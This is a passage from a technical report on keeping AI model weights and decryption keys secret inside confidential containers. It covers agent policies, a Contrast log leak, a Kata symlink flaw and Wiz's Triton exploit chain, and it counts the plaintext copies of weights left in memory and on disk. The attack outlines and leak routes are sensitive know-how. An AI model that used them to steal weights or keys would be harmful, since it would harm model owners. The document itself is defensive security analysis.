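NVIDIA's architecture describes the agent policy as strict and immutable, and as a barrier to "a malicious kubectl exec" (kubectl is the command-line tool for Kubernetes). It also supports genpolicy, a Kata tool that generates a policy from the manifest. But the sample pod in NVIDIA's *Deploy Confidential Containers* has no policy attached, and the guide's next step reads the pod's output with the ordinary log command, so the default in that configuration must permit logs. The sample does not test exec, so an owner who deploys a model this way should supply a policy rather than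 assume that the default blocks exec.

Microsoft chose stricter defaults for Azure. In the preview of Confidential Containers on its Kubernetes service, no one could use exec or read logs without a policy change and a redeployment. Microsoft scheduled that preview to end in March 2026 and listed several replacements, including Azure Container Instances, which runs containers without a cluster for the customer to manage. The policy tool for Azure Container Instances, documented in Microsoft's *az confcom*, has a debug mode, off by default, that permits a shell, output, stack traces and runtime logging. Separate switches control output alone.

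Red Hat's documents conflict on whether the default Kata Agent policy is permissive. *Implement 'Secure by Default' Kata Agent Policy for all CoCo Deployments*, a development plan for version 1.11 that the company has marked as done, replaces an allow-all default with one that blocks exec and logs. But the manual for version 1.12 still tells customers not to use "the default permissive Kata Agent policy" in production. An owner can avoid relying on the default by writing the policy explicitly and requiring its hash before releasing the key.

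The manual calls blocking exec the minimum. Its sample policy also blocks logs and typed input, but it allows CreateContainerRequest without conditions. Without a check on image signatures, which the manual treats as optional, or a rule on which containers may start, an administrator who cannot open a shell in the existing container could try to start another one in the same guest with a program of their choice.

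### A policy that blocks exec and permits logs

Suppose a model owner wants the operator to see error messages but not to enter the container. The central lines of the policy would be:

```
default CreateContainerRequest := false
default ExecProcessRequest := false
default ReadStreamRequest := true
default WriteStreamRequest := false
```

A further rule would accept CreateContainerRequest for the approved image, command and settings, and other lines would permit routine requests such as starting the container. An administrator can't use exec, because no rule overrides the default refusal. Copying files fails too, since it depends on exec. Attach shows the program's output but does not accept input. The log command works as usual.

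With this policy the operator can no longer browse the guest, but everything the program prints still leaves the guest. An exception handler may print the settings that caused an error, including the key. A start-up script may print each command, with its arguments, before running it. In Contrast's case, the approved program wrote a workload secret to its normal log, and a policy that permits logs would not have blocked it.

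An operator can also make the program print output, for example by restarting it if the policy permits it. The agent has a SignalProcessRequest for sending operating-system signals, and some language runtimes respond to a certain signal by printing a stack trace, a list of the functions in progress. Most stack traces contain function names and memory addresses rather than keys, but some error-reporting libraries add the values of variables. The owner should test what the program prints when it fails, restarts or receives a signal, as well as reading its normal logs.

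Refusing ReadStreamRequest closes this channel, which in Contrast requires changing one setting. Refusing it does not affect messages the program sends to a log service over the network or protect against hardware debug mode.

### The 2026 file-copying flaw

The protection also depends on the policy checking the right details. In April 2026 the Kata project disclosed CVE-2026-41326, a flaw that let the host write files outside the area meant for them. *CVE-2026-41326* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, lists versions 3.4.0 to 3.28.0 as affected.

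Most confidential pods need CopyFileRequest because the guest shares no directory with the host but still needs files such as network settings. The policy limited these copies to one directory, but the agent also accepted requests to create symbolic links, which are file names that redirect to another location. CVELogic's *Kata Container has CopyFile Policy Subversion via Symlinks*, a copy of the project's advisory, explains that the policy checked the link's location but not its target. The host could use such a link to overwrite programs in the container image and take data out of the container.

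Contrast had the same flaw because its generated policies made the same check. Corgea's *Contras Affected by CopyFile Policy Subversion via Symlinks* reproduces the advisory, which describes the effect as "a full guest takeover". An attacker needed a process on the host that could connect to the Kata agent, which the untrusted operator has. The confidential VM would have started correctly, with the expected image and policy, and received its secrets before the host replaced a program inside it.

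Under the fix, a link may not be at the top level of the shared directory or use a path that leads upwards, and its target must be a relative path. Markus Rudy, who wrote the patch, noted that these rules exclude some unusual mounts but should still allow ConfigMaps, Secrets and service tokens. Kata included the fix in version 3.29.0, now the minimum version in NVIDIA's installation guide, and Edgeless Systems fixed Contrast in version 1.19.1.

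The owner has to generate and deploy a new policy as well as upgrade the software, because the new checks are in the rules that genpolicy writes. The new policy has a new hash, but if the key broker still accepts the old image and the old hash, the operator can start the vulnerable version and get the key. A handwritten policy that permits every CopyFileRequest, like the one in Red Hat's manual, still lacks the new checks after the upgrade.

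News of the flaw also spread unevenly. Three people had found it independently. The project privately warned Linux distributors on April 16, six days before the planned disclosure, but the required notice to the public mailing list did not follow until May 13, when Solar Designer noticed that it was missing. Fedora's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-41326 kata-containers* (Suckevicz, 2026), still had the status "new" in August. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, which recorded a working demonstration of the attack but judged that attackers could not easily automate it.

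Red Hat's bug report *Setting policy through annotations is ignored* describes a tester attaching a policy to a pod and the system not applying it. Red Hat has since resolved the problem. In another Red Hat bug report, init-data contained no policy, the system did not apply the restrictive default either, and the pod failed to start. That failure is inconvenient but safe. Ignoring a policy is more dangerous because the pod appears to work normally. A test that only checks whether the pod runs would miss this, so the owner should also try a forbidden request and confirm that the agent refuses it.

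### How operators can find faults without a shell

Operators have good reasons to want logs and exec. A model server can fail because of a driver fault, a full disk or a bad setting, and an error message often identifies the cause in seconds. Edgeless Systems leaves logs on by default to support normal Kubernetes work. Microsoft's requirement to redeploy before debugging can make a fault harder to study, because restarting the pod may remove it. Keeping log files inside the guest could also crash the pod in Microsoft's preview, because the container's files were in the VM's memory and a growing log could use it up.

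Red Hat blocks exec and logs by default and lets a developer enable them for one pod through init-data. Edgeless Systems offers a debug shell that requires two separate changes, one to the policy and one to the pod's description. Its *Advanced debugging* calls this access "inherently insecure" and tells customers never to use it with sensitive data. Both methods change the attested configuration, so the key broker can distinguish a debug pod from a production pod and withhold the weight key from the debug pod. The developer can then reproduce the fault with a dummy model. This works for most start-up and configuration faults, but less well for those that appear only with the full model or under real traffic.

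A policy can also permit exec for a short list of exact commands. The Confidential Containers example permits one that prints the current user's name. This is safer than permitting a shell, but each command needs the same scrutiny as the main program, since a diagnostic script that prints the environment would also reveal the key.

The case for allowing exec in production pods that hold a weight key is weak, because a shell exposes both the key and the plaintext weights. The case for allowing logs is stronger, but an owner can refuse ReadStreamRequest and have the program send selected messages over an encrypted connection to a log service the owner controls. The operator still gets basic measurements such as memory use from the agent, and the owner can pass on error codes that contain no free text. With this setup, the operator sees less detail and the owner has to respond when the service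 fails at night.

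## Contrast: a storage secret written to the default log

In May 2025 Edgeless Systems disclosed that a component of Contrast, its software for confidential containers, had been printing a storage secret to the ordinary container log. The company fixed the fault in one version, left the fix out of the next versions, and published a second advisory in August. The advisories, GHSA-h5f8-crrq-4pw8 and GHSA-vxg3-w9rv-rhr2, document the kind of accidental leak that attestation does not catch.

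### From the Coordinator to the host's disk

The leaked value was a workload secret, a key that a program inside a TEE receives after attestation. In Contrast the key broker is a service called the Coordinator. Each pod has a small helper container, the initializer, which runs before the application and contacts the Coordinator for it. Edgeless Systems' *Secrets & recovery* describes how the secret reaches the pod:

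1. When the owner first configures the Coordinator, it generates a random secret seed.
2. The Coordinator calculates a workload secret from this seed and the workload's ID. The same seed and ID always give the same secret.
3. When a pod starts, the Coordinator checks its attestation evidence and sends the initializer the workload secret.
4. The initializer saves the secret in a file for the application. If the owner has asked for encrypted storage, the initializer also uses the secret to open the disk.

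In affected versions, the initializer also printed the secret to standard error, the output stream for diagnostic messages. Like all container output, the secret went to a file on the host, usually in a directory under /var/log/pods, according to Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture*. Kubernetes shows this file to anyone with permission to read the pod's logs. In many clusters, a logging agent on every machine also forwards these files to a central store.

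By default, Kubernetes starts a new log file after 10 MiB and keeps up to five files per container. An initializer prints far less than that, so the line with the secret would normally stay on the disk until Kubernetes removed the pod. A forwarded copy could last much longer.

The secret appeared at the log levels "info" and "debug". A log level sets how much detail a program prints, and "info" was the default. *Contrast workload secrets leak to logs on INFO level* (2025), OSV's copy of the May advisory, points out that the leak therefore affected every installation whose owner had not changed the initializer's log level.

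The security company Miggo compared the code before and after the fix and traced the leak to a single log call. The call was labeled "Requesting cert" but printed the Coordinator's entire response, including the secret. The corrected call prints only three certificate fields.

### Who could read the secret and what it opened

The May advisory lists four parties that were supposed to have access to workload secrets and two groups that gained it through the leak.

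| Party | Access to workload secrets | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Can derive all of them | Yes |
| Initializer | Receives the secret for its own workload | Yes |
| Seed share owner, who can decrypt the Coordinator's seed | Can derive all of them | Yes |
| Workload owner | Can obtain them by changing the deployment's configuration | Yes |
| Kubernetes users with permission to read pod logs | Can read those in the logs they may open | No |
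| Anyone who can read the stored logs, notably the cloud provider | Can read those in the stored logs | No |

The cloud provider gained the most from the leak. Contrast treats the provider's disks as untrusted and encrypts them with LUKS, the standard disk encryption on Linux. The initializer generates the encryption key from the workload secret. A provider that stored both the disk and the log could therefore decrypt everything on the disk, including any plaintext weights that the model server saved there. It could also alter the data, which is probably why the advisory, with a severity score of 7.3 out of 10, rates the threat to integrity as high as the threat to confidentiality.

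Some customers run Vault, a program that stores keys and passwords for other programs, inside Contrast. A model owner could keep a weight key there. Edgeless Systems' *Vault* describes two layers of protection: the workload secret opens the encrypted disk, but Vault also encrypts its own contents, and the key for that stays with the Coordinator. By this description, the leaked secret would open only the outer layer. Edgeless Systems still counted the Vault integration as compromised in its August advisory, which Corgea's *Contrast leaks workload secrets to logs on INFO level* reproduces. An owner with a weight key in an affected Vault should therefore replace the key and encrypt the model again.

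Deployments that didn't use the workload secret, either directly or for encrypted storage, were unaffected. These include applications designed to hide data from the workload owner, which can't use workload secrets because the owner could obtain them. Initializers set to the quieter log level "warn" never printed the secret. An agent policy that refused ReadStreamRequest would have kept the log line inside the guest.

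### Why the leak returned and upgrading was not enough

Edgeless Systems released the first fix in version 1.8.1. The developers had not carried it over to the main branch of the source code, where they prepared new versions, so versions 1.9.0 to 1.12.1 printed the secret again. The August advisory came three months after the first, and version 1.12.2 contained the fix.

In the meantime, the standard advice was misleading. GitLab's *Contrast workload secrets leak to logs on INFO level* (2025) recommends upgrading to "version 1.8.1 or above", but installing 1.9.0 brought the leak back. A vulnerability scanner using the same version range would have reported 1.9.0 as safe. GitLab's separate entry, *Contrast leaks workload secrets to logs on INFO level* (2025), covers the later versions. Edgeless Systems wrote in August that it was defining a process to prevent such regressions.

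Installing 1.12.2 stops the initializer from printing the secret but does not change it. The Coordinator still calculates the secret from the same seed and ID, so a secret logged in May would open the disk in September. Edgeless Systems therefore told customers to initialise Contrast from scratch, which creates a new seed. The owner then has to copy the data to a newly encrypted disk, because the new secret can't open the old disk. Old snapshots and backups of the disk remain exposed, as old copies of a model do after a weight key leaks.

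The workaround in the May advisory was for owners to set the log level to "warn" and regenerate Contrast's configuration. This too prevented new log lines but did not remove a secret already in the log.

### How secrets get into log lines

A developer who logs a whole response usually wants only one or two of its fields. The log statement may be harmless at first and start to leak later, when someone adds a secret to the response. *Is Your Private Information Logged?* (2026), a study of Android apps, found most of the leaked private data inside complex data structures, where developers may not know what they are logging.

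Configuration objects carry the same risk. In *Towards Secure Logging*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 101 security problems in the logging code of 63 software projects. In one, the data-processing system Apache Samza printed its entire configuration, including passwords, because converting the configuration object to text returned every entry. Similarly, in *Secrets are exposed in logs at Information level*, a user of the content management system Squidex reported that, at its default log level, the program printed all its environment variables when it started.

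Error messages leak secrets when a programmer includes the input that caused the error. Yuan and colleagues found this in the database system Apache Hive, which put the arguments of a failed operation into its error messages. If a decryption function did the same, one damaged weight file would make it print the key. In another of their cases, Apache Camel, which connects business applications, logged the commands it ran, including their arguments. A server that logged commands this way and passed the weight key to a decryption tool as an argument would leak the key on every successful start.

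Programs that communicate over HTTP often have a debug setting that prints each request. The Kubernetes client library printed request headers, which can contain access tokens, at verbosity level 7 and above, according to Corgea's *Kubernetes client-go library logs may disclose credentials to unauthorized users*. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2021) records that the fix was incomplete and tokens still appeared at level 9. Hiding the headers doesn't protect a weight key, because the key arrives in the body of the key broker's response.

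Tracing tools can leak a key without any log statement. They record how a request moves through a system and how long each step takes, and some automatically save the arguments of every function they trace. If such a tool traces the function that decrypts the weights, it saves the key along with any other arguments. Like other messages sent over the network, tracing data bypasses the agent policy.

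### Leaks at Facebook and DeepSeek

Large companies have made the same mistake with their users' passwords. In January 2019, a routine review at Facebook found readable passwords in its internal storage, although its login system was designed to keep only a scrambled version. In *Keeping Passwords Secure*, Canahuati (2019) announced that the company would notify hundreds of millions of users. An insider quoted by MacRumors (2019) said that 20,000 employees could access the database containing the passwords. Facebook found no sign of abuse. After discovering more logs, it raised its estimate of affected Instagram users from tens of thousands to millions within a month. A year earlier, Twitter had told its roughly 336 million users to change their passwords after a similar fault (Vanian, 2018).

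The Chinese AI company DeepSeek left a log database open to the internet in January 2025. The cloud-security company Wiz found it within minutes of starting to examine DeepSeek's public addresses. The database required no password and gave anyone who connected full control. One table held more than a million log entries, dating from January 6, with users' chats, API keys (passwords that programs use to call a service) and details of internal systems. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz described a leak of chats and credentials, not model weights. But a central log store receives output from many programs, and if any of them had printed a key for decrypting model weights, that key would have been exposed too.

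### How well the defences work

One defence is a secret type, which wraps a value and prints a placeholder in its place. The developer SuperQ made a change of this kind to a library in Go, the language Contrast is written in. The change, *Customize security logger to avoid logging secret values*, added a "safe string printer" and logged only the safe parameters. If the secret in the Coordinator's response had been of such a type, printing the whole response would probably have been harmless.

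The wrapper protects a value only while the value stays inside it. The program has to unwrap a key to decrypt anything with it, and an error message or a tracing tool can then print the plain bytes. Objects that represent network messages often come from a code generator, and these objects hold secrets as plain bytes from the start. In Go, the standard print functions ignore a wrapper's custom text when the secret is in a private field of a larger object, and print the underlying value instead.

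Redaction removes secrets from a message before the program or a log collector stores it. Some tools look for field names such as "password". Yuan and colleagues describe how redaction failed in the messaging system Apache Kafka. Kafka printed unrecognised settings without masking them, so if an administrator misspelled the name of a password setting, the password appeared in the log. Apache Hive had a working redaction function but called it only after logging the text.

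Other tools search for patterns in the values. In *SDLog*, Aghili, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 41 search patterns from research papers and three companies on 32,000 log lines from 16 systems. The best pattern for IP addresses, which have a regular form, found 85% of them, while the best pattern for IDs, which have no regular form, found 23.5%. One pattern for the hardware addresses of network devices found none of them because it only matched an address that was alone on its line, and a minor correction raised this to 100%. The detection rate for web addresses ranged from 9% to 99%, depending on the order in which the patterns ran.

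Aghili and colleagues also trained a language model for the task. It found 91.2% of the sensitive values in systems it had not seen, and 99.5% after training on 100 examples from the system being tested. These results are much better, but the tests did not include keys or passwords. Even a filter that misses only one value in 200 is a weak safeguard for a weight key that the program prints every time it starts.

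To keep a key from the cloud provider, the owner has to redact the logs inside the pod, for example with a second container that reads the application's log file and prints a cleaned version. A logging agent on the host receives the text after it has left the guest, so redacting there can keep the key from the log vendor but not from the provider.

Scanning stored logs finds a leak only after it has happened, though the owner then knows to replace the secret. The available measurements of scanner accuracy come mostly from source code. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) compared nine scanners. GitHub's was right in 75% of its alerts but found only 6% of the secrets. TruffleHog found up to 52%, but 94% of its alerts were false. Gitleaks had the best overall balance, but more than half of its alerts were false.

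The text around a secret can also hide it from a scanner. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) tested three scanners, one of them her own, on generated credentials placed in different surroundings. Hers found at least 99.8% in ten kinds of surroundings but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen. Most credentials rarely end in a hyphen, and hexadecimal keys never do. More seriously, for six of the nine credential types Gitleaks could detect, it missed the credential entirely if an unexpected character followed it. This matters for logs because different programs put different characters after a value, such as a comma or a bracket.

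A scanner that searches for a known key can miss it when the log encodes it differently, as GitHub's log masking can. For example, Go's standard text output prints a byte slice as decimal numbers, while its JSON output uses Base64.

Reviewing the source code can catch a leak before release. Yuan and colleagues gave their 101 examples to eight language models, which identified the right category of fault in 12.9% to 52.5% of cases. Those models are now old (the strongest were DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1), and current ones probably do better. The test contained no correct logging code, so it could not measure false alarms.

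An allowlist lets through only the fields that a developer has named, so a new secret field stays out of the log by default. The corrected Contrast call works this way, and WhatsApp's Private Processing does the same for all the logs it exports. Secrets can still leak through a permitted field that contains free text, such as an error message. An allowlist in the program's logging code also doesn't cover libraries that write directly to standard error, or the text that a program prints when it crashes, but refusing ReadStreamRequest covers both.

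A simple test before each release would probably have caught both Contrast leaks. The developer runs the program with a dummy secret at every log level, makes it fail in a few ways, and searches all the output for the dummy in each likely encoding. The test can miss leaks in situations the developer doesn't think to try, but the initializer printed its secret on every normal start at the default setting. The test has to run on every branch that produces a release, or a release can ship without a fix, as version 1.9.0 did.

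## NVIDIA Triton: decrypted weights in files, shared memory and caches

Contrast printed its secret to a log, but programs can also reveal internal details in the error messages they return to clients. In August 2025 the security company Wiz published an attack that starts with such a message. It targets NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, an open-source program that loads models and answers requests to them over a network. Microsoft, Amazon and American Express are among its users, according to Dataconomy's *Wiz finds exploit chain in Nvidia AI inference software* (2025). An attacker who controls a Triton server does not need the weight key, because the server has already decrypted the model and may have several plaintext copies of it.

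### From an error message to control of the server

Triton hands each request to a backend, a component that runs models from one framework. Wiz studied the backend for models written in Python, which several other backends also use internally. It consists of two processes, one that handles requests and one that runs the model. They exchange data through shared memory, a region of RAM that several processes can open by name. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes an attack in three steps:

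1. The attacker sends a very large request. The backend fails to enlarge its shared-memory region and returns an error message containing the region's full name, which includes a long random part and should have stayed private.
2. Triton lets clients place their inputs and outputs in shared memory to avoid sending large amounts of data over the network. The attacker registers the leaked name as a region of their own. Triton does not check who owns it, so the attacker can now read and change the backend's private region with ordinary requests.
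3. The region also holds the control data with which the two processes coordinate. By altering it, the attacker can make the backend access memory outside the region or act on forged messages, and can work from there towards running their own code.

The attack required no password. Wiz kept the details of the last step private, and listed model theft as a possible consequence without demonstrating it. SecurityWeek reported that two of the three vulnerabilities were of high severity: CVE-2025-23319, which can let an attacker run code, and CVE-2025-23320, which can disclose information. The third, CVE-2025-23334, can also disclose information and was of medium severity.

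MITRE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), the official record of the first flaw, lists every version before 25.07 as affected, on Windows and Linux. Wiz reported the chain to NVIDIA on May 15, 2025, and NVIDIA published the fix on August 4. The fix requires updating both the server and the Python backend to 25.07, but that version still had serious flaws. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists another vulnerability in the Python backend that let attackers run code, and the UAE Cyber Security Council describes one that corrupted memory through a shared-memory region. NVIDIA fixed both in version 25.08.

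Running Triton in a confidential VM would not have stopped the attack, because the malicious requests arrive at the same address as legitimate ones. After an update, the owner also has to withdraw approval of the old image's hash, as with the Kata flaw.

A gateway in front of the server could have blocked the second step, because registering a shared-memory region is a separate call from requesting an answer. The call is useful only to clients on the same machine, so a server with only remote clients doesn't need to accept it. The gateway could also have replaced detailed error messages with a short code, which would have kept the region's name from the attacker.

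The shared memory region in this attack carries requests, answers and control data, but normally no weights. The weights are at risk in the last step, when the attacker's code runs as part of the server and can read whatever the server can read.

### Counting the copies

If the guest decrypts the example model (70 billion parameters, 140 GB) to an ordinary file on its virtual disk and the server loads it from there, that file is the first full plaintext copy.

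When the server reads the file, Linux keeps the contents in an in-memory page cache to speed up later reads. If the guest has enough free memory, this cache can hold a second full copy of the file.

The server's own memory may hold a third copy, depending on how the server reads the file. Many loaders use memory mapping, which makes a file appear as part of a process's memory, so the process works directly with the pages in the page cache. NVIDIA describes the loader for safetensors, Hugging Face's widely used format for weight files, as working this way. It maps the file, creates an empty tensor (an array of numbers) on the GPU and copies the data into it. A loader that first reads everything into its own buffers can need another 140 GB of main memory, at least briefly.

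Staging buffers, which hold data on its way to the GPU, are much smaller. The largest tensor in Meta's Llama 3 70B, the table that represents its vocabulary, is about 2.1 GB, so a loader that moves one tensor at a time needs a buffer of roughly that size. The bounce buffer contains only ciphertext, so it does not expose plaintext weights.

GPU memory then holds a full copy, divided among several GPUs if one is too small. The machine now has 420 GB of plaintext weights across the disk, the page cache and the GPUs. If the guest decrypts to a tmpfs instead, the total is 280 GB, because a tmpfs file is already in the page cache and reading it doesn't create another copy there.

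Converting the weights can add more plaintext. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, which reduces this model to about 70 GB at eight bits or 35 GB at four. If the server makes an eight-bit version at start-up and saves it to disk, the file adds 70 GB and the page cache can hold up to 70 GB more, bringing the total to as much as 560 GB.

A quantized copy is slightly less accurate than the original but still works, and a thief can transfer it faster. At four bits, it crosses a one-gigabit-per-second link in under five minutes, compared with nearly 19 for the original. In January 2024, a quantized 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and hobbyists were soon running it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The customer had received the model legitimately, not stolen it from a server,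 but the compressed copy was good enough for people to want it.

The table shows how long each copy lasts. "Gone" means no program can still open the copy as a file or use it as a tensor. Freed memory, including GPU memory, can still contain old data until something overwrites it.

| Plaintext copy | Size | After the process restarts | After the container restarts | After the VM restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
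| File on the guest's disk | 140 GB | Remains | Remains if it is on a mounted volume | Remains if the disk is persistent |
| File in a tmpfs | 140 GB | Remains | Remains if the tmpfs belongs to the pod or the VM | Gone |
| Page cache for a file on disk | Up to 140 GB | Usually remains | Usually remains while the file exists | Gone |
| The server's own buffers | None if it maps the file, otherwise up to 140 GB | Gone | Gone | Gone |
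| Staging buffers | Megabytes to about 2 GB | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| GPU memory | 140 GB | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Saved quantized or compiled version | 35 to 140 GB | Remains | Same as the original file | Same as the original file |

In Confidential Containers, all containers in a pod share one VM, so the VM keeps running when a single container restarts. The page cache and any tmpfs that belongs to the pod therefore survive a crash of the inference server. Deleting the pod ends the VM and removes both.

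An owner can remove some copies earlier. Linux lets a program read a file without using the page cache, or ask the system to drop cached pages afterwards. Deleting a tmpfs file frees its memory only once every process has closed and unmapped it. If a server keeps the file mapped after loading the weights onto the GPU, the second copy stays in memory even though the file no longer appears in any directory.

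### What common serving software saves

Most of this software was built for models that are not secret, and it keeps copies to make the next start faster. Hugging Face's libraries save downloaded models in a cache folder in the user's home directory, where they stay until someone deletes them. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, uses the same folder unless the administrator names another. A model that the owner uploaded encrypted is still encrypted in this folder, but the folder will also contain plaintext if the decryption tool writes its output there, which is an easy choice because the server already reads from it.

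Kubernetes administrators often put this cache on a shared volume so that new pods do not have to download the model again. This is harmless if the cached model is encrypted, but if it is decrypted, the plaintext is stored outside the guest, where the operator may be able to read it.

Hugging Face's Accelerate library, which spreads a large model over the available hardware, can write layers to a folder on disk when they fit in neither GPU nor main memory. An owner who gives the guest too little memory may therefore write plaintext weights to disk unintentionally. The lighter setting of vLLM's sleep mode, which frees the GPU for other work, moves the weights to main memory and so creates a 140 GB copy there long after loading has finished. vLLM's cache of compiled code is less of a concern because it normally contains generated programs and no weights.

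Triton loads models from a directory called the model repository. If the repository is in a cloud object store, Triton first copies it to a temporary local folder and deletes the folder when the server shuts down. If the server crashes, the folder may remain on disk, and restarting the server then creates a second copy.

Compiled models need the most attention. NVIDIA's TensorRT compiles a model into an engine, a file optimized for a particular type of GPU that includes the weights by default. The usual process for large language models converts the original files to an intermediate format and then builds the engine. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, this can leave three copies of the weights, about 140 GB each, in three directories. If the administrator turns on engine caching, Triton can also save engines that it builds while loading a model. TensorRT can build engines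 without weights and add the weights at loading time, which reduces the number of files to protect.

The simplest way to avoid such by-products is to quantize and compile the model before encrypting it, so that the guest only has to load the result. Quantization can be necessary anyway because of hardware limits. The Kubernetes edition of NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* supports the RTX Pro 6000 only with a single GPU per confidential VM. That GPU has about 96 GB of memory, so the 140 GB model does not fit but an eight-bit version does. To compile the engine before encryption, the owner needs either a trusted machine with the same type of GPU or a separate attested VM that only compiles and encrypts.

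### Decrypting to a file or during loading

A guest can avoid creating the decrypted file by decrypting the weights as it loads them, for example with Tensorizer, an open-source loader from the cloud company CoreWeave. According to CoreWeave's *Tensor Encryption*, Tensorizer splits the weights into chunks of up to 2 MiB, encrypts each chunk separately and adds a code that reveals any change to it. The 140 GB model becomes about 67,000 chunks, which several processor cores can decrypt at once. The tensors' names, shapes and data types stay readable in the encrypted file, so someone with access to the bucket can learn the model's architecture but not its parameters.

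vLLM's *Loading Models with CoreWeave’s Tensorizer* describes the loader as sending tensors from disk or a network address "directly to the GPU", with less use of main memory. When the weights are encrypted, the CPU has to decrypt them first, so plaintext still passes through main memory, but only a part of the model at a time. After loading, the machine has one full copy, on the GPU, compared with two or three for a decrypted file.

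Encryption is optional in Tensorizer. The owner has to convert the model to Tensorizer's format before vLLM can use the loader, and the example in vLLM's documentation saves the converted model in a cloud storage bucket. An owner who forgets to turn on encryption during the conversion uploads 140 GB of plaintext weights.

Streaming also requires the inference server to hold the key. With a decrypted file, a separate tool can fetch the weight key, decrypt the model and exit before the server accepts its first request. An attacker who later takes over the server can copy the weights but will not find the key in the server's memory. With Tensorizer, the server process decrypts the weights itself. The loading code in vLLM reads the key from a file and stores the decryption parameters in the loader's configuration, where they may remain after loading. If someone adds a line that prints the whole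 configuration, as Apache Samza's developers did, the key could end up in the log.

vLLM can load the key file from a network address, which it opens with the same settings as the model. If the owner stores the key in the same bucket as the encrypted weights, encryption adds almost no protection, and the key broker does not control who can read the key. In a confidential VM, the guest should write the key to a tmpfs after attestation and delete the file once the model has loaded.

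A third method is to mount the encrypted model as a directory whose files the guest decrypts whenever a program reads them, as in Alibaba Cloud's example. The server needs no changes, and no complete decrypted file exists on disk. But reading the model once can fill the page cache with 140 GB of plaintext, and the program that decrypts the files has to keep the key for as long as the directory is in use.

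A server that streams the weights needs the key again at every restart, so the key broker can withhold the key if the owner has withdrawn approval. If a decrypted file is still there, the server can restart without requesting the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a check that a service cannot start once the model provider has disabled its key, and a leftover decrypted file could make a deployment fail that check.

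If the guest has enough memory, the safest of these methods is probably to decrypt to a tmpfs with a separate tool and delete the file after loading. This leaves one plaintext copy of the weights, on the GPU, and keeps the key out of the program that outsiders can reach. However, Linux by default limits a tmpfs to half of the machine's RAM, so a 140 GB file requires a guest with 280 GB or a higher limit. The owner must also ensure that the guest cannot move tmpfs pages to an unencrypted swap disk. Streaming is better when memory is short, as long as the server discards the key before it opens its network port. That is difficult to do reliably in Python, where programmers have little control over how many copies of a value exist.

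### Where NVIDIA's reference architectures decrypt the model

NVIDIA has published two reference architectures for deploying proprietary models on other companies' hardware, one for stand-alone confidential VMs and one for Kubernetes. The open-source software for the Kubernetes version reached general release in May 2026, and NVIDIA last updated the VM version on June 1. NVIDIA says that in both, once the guest has the key, the program "reads model artifacts inside protected memory". This could mean either reading a file in a tmpfs or streaming, so the model provider has to choose between them.

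In the VM architecture, NVIDIA allows the encrypted weights to be stored in the VM image, on encrypted storage that the guest mounts, or in a separate service that the guest downloads them from after it boots. Putting them in the image means everything is delivered together, but the image grows by 140 GB and every new version of the model requires a new image. With a separate download, the owner can update the model without rebuilding the system, but the guest has to check that it received the right file, since an attacker who controls the storage could substitute another. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* therefore requires the parties to specify the file's hash, its encryption method and its signature or origin. They also have to agree on how caches behave, and the owner can use that discussion to ask where decrypted copies will end up.

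NVIDIA's partner Fortanix, which provides the attestation and key services for the VM version, documents a complete procedure:

1. The model owner creates a key pair in Fortanix's key management service and exports the public key.
2. The owner encrypts the model with the public key and builds the encrypted file into a container image, which goes into the VM image.
3. When the VM starts, an attestation client runs before the application and obtains a certificate.
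4. The application uses the certificate to identify itself to the key management service and decrypts the model.

The last step in Fortanix's example writes the decrypted model to a new file in a location the owner chooses. The guest then holds both the encrypted and decrypted versions, 280 GB in total, before the server loads anything. Fortanix permits other encryption methods, so an owner could replace this step with a streaming loader.

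The test machines in the VM edition of NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* had about 1,500 GB of usable RAM, enough for ten copies of the example model. But the document's sample command for launching a guest assigns 64 GB, less than half of one copy. An owner who starts from that command and decrypts the model to a file will have to give the guest more memory or put the file on the guest's encrypted disk.

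NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can access plaintext weights to be inside the attested boundary. This includes the inference server, any conversion tool, any cache shared between servers and any helper that decrypts files. A shared cache on the host, common in ordinary Kubernetes clusters, would break the rule if it contained decrypted weights.

The Kubernetes architecture allows the same arrangement. The Kubernetes edition of NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a pod that mounts or downloads the model as ciphertext and decrypts it after key release. The architecture also supports encrypted container images, which the guest downloads and unpacks in its own protected memory. If an owner puts the weights in such an image and relies on the image's encryption alone, unpacking produces ordinary plaintext files that stay in guest memory for as long as the pod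 runs. The server cannot remove them after loading them onto the GPU, because deleting a file from an image layer only hides it. Encrypting the weights separately inside the image avoids this.

### Models recovered from memory

Researchers have recovered encrypted models from running phone apps on a large scale. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 41% did not protect their models, and anyone could copy them out of the app's installation file. The other 59%, about 870 apps, used encryption or some other protection. The researchers ran protected apps, searched their memory for decrypted models, and recovered models from 66% of them, using methods they described as unsophisticated. Many of the models were commercial products for tasks such as face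 recognition and reading bank cards.

The phone's user controls the phone and can inspect the memory of any app on it, whereas a confidential VM denies the machine's operator that access. The 66% is therefore weak evidence of how often an operator could read weights from a properly configured TEE. It is more relevant to a model that is encrypted on disk but run on an ordinary server, where an administrator has the same access as the phone's user. It may also apply to an attacker who has taken over an inference server inside a TEE, since that attacker reads memory from inside the TEE.

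There appears to be no public record of anyone stealing a model's weights from a server through the Triton flaws or by finding a leftover decrypted copy. According to Dataconomy, Wiz researcher Nir Ohfeld said in August 2025 that there was no evidence of attackers using the flaws. This is only modest reassurance, because many companies would not announce such a theft, and in a confidential VM the operator cannot see which files a program reads.

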